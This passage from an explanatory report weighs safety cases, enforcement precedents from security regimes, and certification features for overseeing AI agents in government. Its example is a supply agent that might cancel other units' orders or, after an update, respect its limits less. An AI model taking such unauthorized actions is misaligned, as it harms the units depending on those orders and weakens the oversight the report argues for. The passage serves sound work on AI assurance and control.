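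Critics say that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because they are very hard to write well or review effectively. Buhl and colleagues cite several of these critics, including Nancy Leveson, who helped develop the STPA-Sec method of joint analysis. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They add that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable case for future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

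Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, share some of the critics' concerns. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards. In their method, Assurance 2.0, authors and reviewers add explicit doubts to the argument, and the authors must refute each doubt or record it as a residual risk.

For the supply agent, the claim might be that it doesn't cancel other units' orders, and the evidence might be the 5,000 clean tests. A reviewer could object that none of those tests involved a shortage. The program would have to run more tests or ask the official to accept the uncertainty. This would keep a known doubt from being dropped before the official signed, but it wouldn't reveal one that nobody had thought of.

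Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that AI assurance can address the wrong risks, use inadequate methods or fail to explain its claims to the people who need them. They criticized the safety commitments that AI developers had made by 2024 for concentrating on extreme dangers, because small harms can also become intolerable if a widely used system repeats them often enough. A vendor's safety case might show that a model can't help anyone build a weapon without covering canceled orders, so the department would need to add its own case for the agent.

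### What security regimes show about enforcement

A good safety case does little if nobody checks it. RAND's study looked at how other industries, including nuclear, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards, make companies follow security standards. The text describes seven regimes, although one of the tables lists eight. All of them concern security rather than behavior, so they help more with staffing and enforcement than with deciding what to test.

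Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Security gaps tended to be more common when one of these was weak. They lacked the data to say which regime produced the best security, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

The strongest evidence from the precedents is against relying on organizations to assess themselves. US health officials relied mainly on self-assessments in the early years of the health privacy law. When they began auditing a sample of organizations, they found widespread noncompliance. The Department of Defense at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. The department has the same reason to check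 AI vendors' tests of their own models.

Independent checks need staff. At one point, only 60 investigators enforced the health privacy law, which covers more than a million organizations:

1,000,000 ÷ 60 = about 16,700 organizations for each investigator

The government has far fewer AI vendors to oversee, but each may offer several models, each model may run many agents, and each agent may change every few months. A second signature would add little if the official's staff only had time to read the vendor's summary.

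Requirements can also become outdated. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Behavioral tests for AI would become outdated much sooner, so whoever wrote them would need money to keep revising them.

### Which features carry over

The parts of the precedents that depend on consequences and responsibilities apply to AI much better than the parts that depend on knowing how a machine works.

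| Feature | Does it carry over? | For the supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for a defined use | Yes | Approve it to handle supply requests but not to plan convoys |
| More rigor where failure would do more harm | Yes | Test it more before it orders blood than before it orders chairs |
| Independent testing | Yes | Keep some test requests that the vendor has never seen |
| Checking changes for side effects | Yes, for more kinds of change | Include new instructions, tools and data access |
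| Tests agreed before an update | Partly | Repeat the whole set, because a new model can change any behavior |
| Trust based on a rigorous development process | Only for ordinary software | Rely on it for the guard but not for the model |
| Failure rates calculated from the parts | Mostly no | Measure the whole agent and treat the result as an estimate |
| Long-lasting approval of one design | No | End the approval when the model changes, unless the new version passes |

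The FDA's change control plans are the nearest precedent for agreeing on tests in advance, but they suit planned changes to a single-purpose device. An update to a general-purpose model may make it better at reading requests but worse at respecting limits, even if the vendor intended only the improvement. The department could still agree beforehand on a minimum score and on failures, such as canceling another unit's order, that would block an update regardless of its average score.

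The power to stop a system after approval also carries over to AI, where it matters more because tests before deployment prove less. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, and a watch officer can disconnect a military system. But stopping the supply agent would help only if people could take over its work. If the office receives 1,000 requests a day and a clerk can process 40, it would need 25 clerks. With only 5, the backlog would grow by 800 requests a day, and the official who ought to switch off a faulty agent would have a strong reason to leave it running.
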